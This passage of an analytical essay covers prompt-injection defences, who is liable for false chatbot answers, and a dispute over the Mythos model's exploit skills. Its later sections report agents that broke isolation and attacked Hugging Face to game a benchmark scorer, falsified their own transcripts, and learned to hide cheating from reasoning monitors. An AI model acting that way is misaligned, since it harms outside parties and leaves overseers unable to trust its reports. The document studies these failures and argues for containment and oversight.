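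The documentation also undercuts one of the blog's claims. In the Cloudflare post, Ottenheimer writes that Wirken's code won't compile if it lets one messaging channel reach another. According to the documentation, this compiler check exists but is not yet used on the path that real messages take, and the separation depends on running each channel as its own process. Separate processes are still a real barrier, but a more ordinary one than he advertised. Other parts of Wirken have improved. Version 1.6, whose documentation is preserved on Ecosyste.ms, ran shell commands directly on the host computer if the container system was unavailable, while version 1.13 does not run them in that case.

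Browsers are a harder case because an agent is useful there when it can work across sites. Ordinary browsers keep each website's data away from the others. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, argue that browser agents break this protection because their tasks often cross those boundaries. OpenAI launched its own AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training an automated attacker to find weaknesses so that the company can patch them before criminals use them. This should make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but it doesn't restore the separation between sites. OpenAI itself has said that some of these attacks will probably persist, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

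Isolation and least privilege also limit only the actions a model can take, so they don't stop injected text from corrupting its output. Suppose the recruiter's model has no network access or passwords, and can only read a CV and write down a number. It satisfies every rule above, but the hidden line can still earn the applicant a top score. The defence against a corrupted output is the same as against a fabricated one, which is for somebody to check it against a source that neither the model nor the attacker wrote.

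NCC Group slightly overstates the history when it says that control flow and data are now identical "for the first time in widespread application security". Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as callers' voices, and people learned to make free calls by whistling the right tone. NCSC traces several other famous software flaws to the same confusion of data with instructions. Telephone companies fixed the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel, and database programmers did so by adopting parameterised queries. The new difficulty is that LLMs have no established equivalent.

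Partial defenses exist where the data has a fixed form. In a paper that Schneier discussed in August 2025, researchers planted misleading entries in the system logs that AI agents use to maintain computer networks, and the agents responded with harmful repairs, such as replacing a program with an older, vulnerable version. The researchers then built a filter that relies on the logs' regular structure and how little of their content comes from users. In their tests, it reliably blocked the attacks without disrupting the agents' normal work. CVs, emails and web pages lack this structure. People use LLMs to interpret the free text in these documents, so a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would also remove much of what they wanted the model to read.

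## Is unreliable AI a security and liability problem or an alignment problem?

No filter catches every planted instruction and no training method stops every guess, so some bad output will reach people who rely on it. Ottenheimer wants the companies that sell the software to be held responsible for the damage. He ended his bear-spray post on flyingpenguin with a proposal: "Integrity breaches should be reported, like privacy breaches, with fines." He didn't explain who should report what to whom, or how large the fines should be.

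In the same post he compares calling ChatGPT "AI" to calling a pile of rubble in a river an engineered bridge for people to drive across. The comparison is unfair as a description of the product, and in one way it understates the danger, because drivers can see that rubble isn't a bridge, while a chatbot is right often enough that people stop checking. It works better as an argument about duty, since the wrong begins when someone sells the rubble as a crossing. A real bridge also has a weight limit and an engineer who vouches for it, whereas a general-purpose chatbot usually comes with little more than a notice that it can make mistakes.

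### What a reporting rule would need

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that learns of a personal data breach must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Accidental alteration of personal data counts as a breach, so companies in Europe already have to report one kind of integrity breach. Ottenheimer would extend this duty to statements that software has made up.

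A duty to report every false answer would produce more reports than a regulator could handle, so the rule needs a threshold. The harm from a single answer is a poor basis for one. Suppose people ask a chatbot about the dose of a common drug 20,000 times a month, and it gets the dose wrong 0.5% of the time. That makes 100 wrong answers. If one person in ten acts on the answer without checking, ten people a month take the wrong dose. A sensible rule would have the company report the fault once, with its error rate and the number of people exposed. It would also count small harms from the same model together, which Schneier's test of "widespread harm" left open.

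Someone also has to notice the breach, and this is where the analogy with privacy is weakest. Data thieves often leave traces, such as an unusual download, a ransom note or a file for sale. A false answer looks like any other answer in the company's logs, and the person who received it probably asked because they didn't know the answer, so they may not notice the error. The company could search for errors, but that would mean reading its customers' private conversations. It also has a reason not to look if its duty to report begins only when it becomes aware of a breach.

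The payment card industry, where Ottenheimer used to work as an assessor, has a partial answer to this. Merchants have to show every year that they follow the card networks' security rules, whether or not anyone has stolen anything. An equivalent for AI would be a duty to test models regularly on medicine, law and other subjects with good reference data, and to publish the error rates. Such testing would probably find more faults than waiting for complaints.

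Detection also determines how large the fines must be. Suppose a right answer is worth v to the company, a wrong one brings a fine f if the regulator catches it, and the regulator catches a share d of wrong answers. Abstaining is worth nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, the company expects to gain

pv − (1 − p)df

from letting it answer. This is above zero only when p is greater than df/(v + df). If the regulator catches every error, a fine of three times v makes it worthwhile to answer only when the model is more than 75% sure. The fine then does the same job as the negative marking that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. This is the best argument for fines, because they would reward companies for teaching models to abstain. But if the regulator catches one error in a hundred, the fine has to be 300 times v to have the same effect.

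The last requirement is someone with a duty to report. Privacy law splits that duty between the company that decides how to use the data, which reports breaches to the regulator, and any supplier that handles the data for it, which must tell the company about them. The same split could work for AI. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot would report when the chatbot harms them, and the developer of the underlying model would have to warn the hospital about known faults. For someone who uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI fills both roles.

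### Who pays now

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the company that deployed a chatbot liable for what it told a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said the reduced bereavement fare could be claimed afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The case is a weaker precedent for LLMs than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims and doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also never explained what kind of software the chatbot was, and Moffatt used it in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

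*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) had the opposite outcome. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor actual damages.

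Courts punish lawyers who file invented citations. Smyth (2026), in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in Oregon imposed $110,000 in sanctions on two lawyers who had submitted 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations. Clients can be harmed too. In the same month, a family lost its appeal in a trust dispute when the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed it because their lawyer had cited cases that don't exist. A database kept by the lawyer Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,300 cases worldwide in which a court or tribunal has commented on AI fabrications in legal filings. None of the penalties that Smyth describes fell on the maker of the model. Sanctioning the lawyers is fair, since they have a duty to read what they cite, but it gives developers little reason to change anything.

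Smyth argues that general-purpose models have an architectural flaw because they can't verify that a case exists, and that lawyers should use tools connected to legal databases. LexisNexis, where Smyth is general counsel, sells such tools, but looking a case up does remedy this kind of fabrication and is easy to require.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closest to making the developer pay. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

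However, the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost money, Walters, who feared for his reputation, or the sanctioned lawyers, who lost both. It might help a patient who took a wrong dose, but the patient would face another obstacle, because the directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product, in a case about a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI company could argue that a false answer is the same kind of bad advice. The patient could reply that a newspaper only carries advice while an LLM generates it, so generating it badly is the defect.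 The patient has the better argument, but the courts will have to decide.

The law can therefore make an airline honour its chatbot's promise, and it can punish a lawyer, but it seldom makes the developer pay for an ordinary false answer, which is where Ottenheimer wants fines. In each of these cases, the error came to light because somebody could check it against the airline's fare policy, the text of the lawsuit or the law reports, but many people who ask a chatbot a question have no such record.

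### Can outsiders check what the companies claim?

A regulator would depend heavily on what companies disclose, and Ottenheimer complains in many of his 2026 posts that outsiders can't check it. In flyingpenguin's *Why We Need a Separation of AI Church and State*, he likens AI labs to the medieval Church and calls their capability claims "never independently proven". His main target is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* focuses on a figure in Anthropic's report. The model built working exploits in 72.4% of trials on code from the Firefox browser, but in only 4.4% once Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs, and the test ran without some of the browser's defences. Ottenheimer dismisses the remaining exploit-building as "mechanical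 follow-through". In June, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) added that people had checked only 1,752 of the 23,019 vulnerabilities the model reported. flyingpenguin's *Still No Evidence Mythos Better at Security Than Self-hosted LLMs* cites curl, a heavily audited program in which Mythos found one minor flaw.

The main reply is that turning a bug into a working exploit is the hard part. Ottenheimer relies on a study in which cheap models recognised the same bugs, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, notes that the study did not test whether they could build an exploit. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, tested this on 41 known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with its defences switched on and each result checked automatically. Mythos Preview gained full code execution on 18 of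 them. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one bug and only with OpenAI's command-line tool. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits. Its advantage in finding bugs was less clear, because Anthropic's partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. Ottenheimer was wrong about exploits but has a reasonable case about discovery. He has since allowed, in flyingpenguin's *Got Local?*, that the capability is "real, perhaps", while still objecting that the public can't run the model the testers evaluated.

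### Failures with no false fact and no attacker

Ottenheimer usually blames the people who own and run a system. In *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, also on flyingpenguin, he answers Jürgen Geuter, a critic who writes as "tante" and argues that AI is inherently fascist, much as an atom bomb inherently requires a centralised state. Ottenheimer replies that the fault lies in ownership and operation, since anyone can download Apertus, an open model from two Swiss universities, and run it without its makers. His remedy is to own and operate AI differently, for example through public computing and workers' control over its use. This answers Geuter's political claim well, but it helps less with behaviour that a model acquires in training, because anyone who downloads the model also gets that behaviour.

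The strongest evidence for treating such behaviour as a separate problem comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to break into software. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

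No outsider had planted an instruction, and a factual error doesn't explain the behaviour either. The agents did hold one important false belief, that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, it would not have, and the agents had already worked out how to produce answers it would accept. With better information, they could have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone, which would have done less damage but would still have been cheating.

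Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and here the agents pursued the score instead. Punishing the visible signs of such cheating can hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when the reasoning it wrote before answering revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and went on cheating, so anyone who read its reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

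Ottenheimer and Schneier could call both cases integrity failures, since their definition of integrity covers completeness as well as accuracy, and reasoning that leaves out a plan to cheat is incomplete. But the label wouldn't help an engineer much, because the cause is what the training rewarded. Fabricated output has a similar cause, since tests reward guessing, so alignment researchers can fairly call part of Ottenheimer's subject an alignment problem.

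### What containment can do, and what it can't explain

A security engineer can reply that an agent's motive hardly matters. The OpenAI agents could communicate because their shared software repository did not isolate its users. Proper isolation would have closed that route whatever the agents' goals. Motive also hardly affects accountability, since OpenAI launched the agents and Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether they were pursuing a score or money. Ottenheimer's Wirken gateway is already built on the assumption that an agent may act against its owner without any outside attack.

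METR's findings about transcripts also support this reply. The agents studied how to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. An overseer therefore needs a record that the agent can't alter or add false entries to, which is a familiar security requirement.

Ottenheimer's reporting rule would also work better for break-ins than for the false answers he designed it for. An attack on another company is rare and serious, it leaves evidence, and it is clear who ran the agents. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Much now depends on companies' goodwill, since OpenAI invited METR in and could redact non-public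 information from its report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A legal duty to report incidents and admit investigators would reduce that pressure.

But containment doesn't explain why agents given impossible tasks attacked another company instead of reporting that the tasks were impossible. Without an explanation, nobody can predict what the next model will do in a different setting, where the temptation may be a sales target or a deadline. Containment also closes only the routes that someone has thought of. To open another route, an agent would need to be able to build a working exploit from a known flaw, which is the skill that Ottenheimer played down in Mythos.

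Fines would give companies a strong reason to look for the cause, but they could also encourage concealment, much as the penalty in OpenAI's experiment did. If a company is fined for every incident it reports, its cheapest option may be to report fewer incidents or to train its models until the signs of misconduct disappear. The rule would have to punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.
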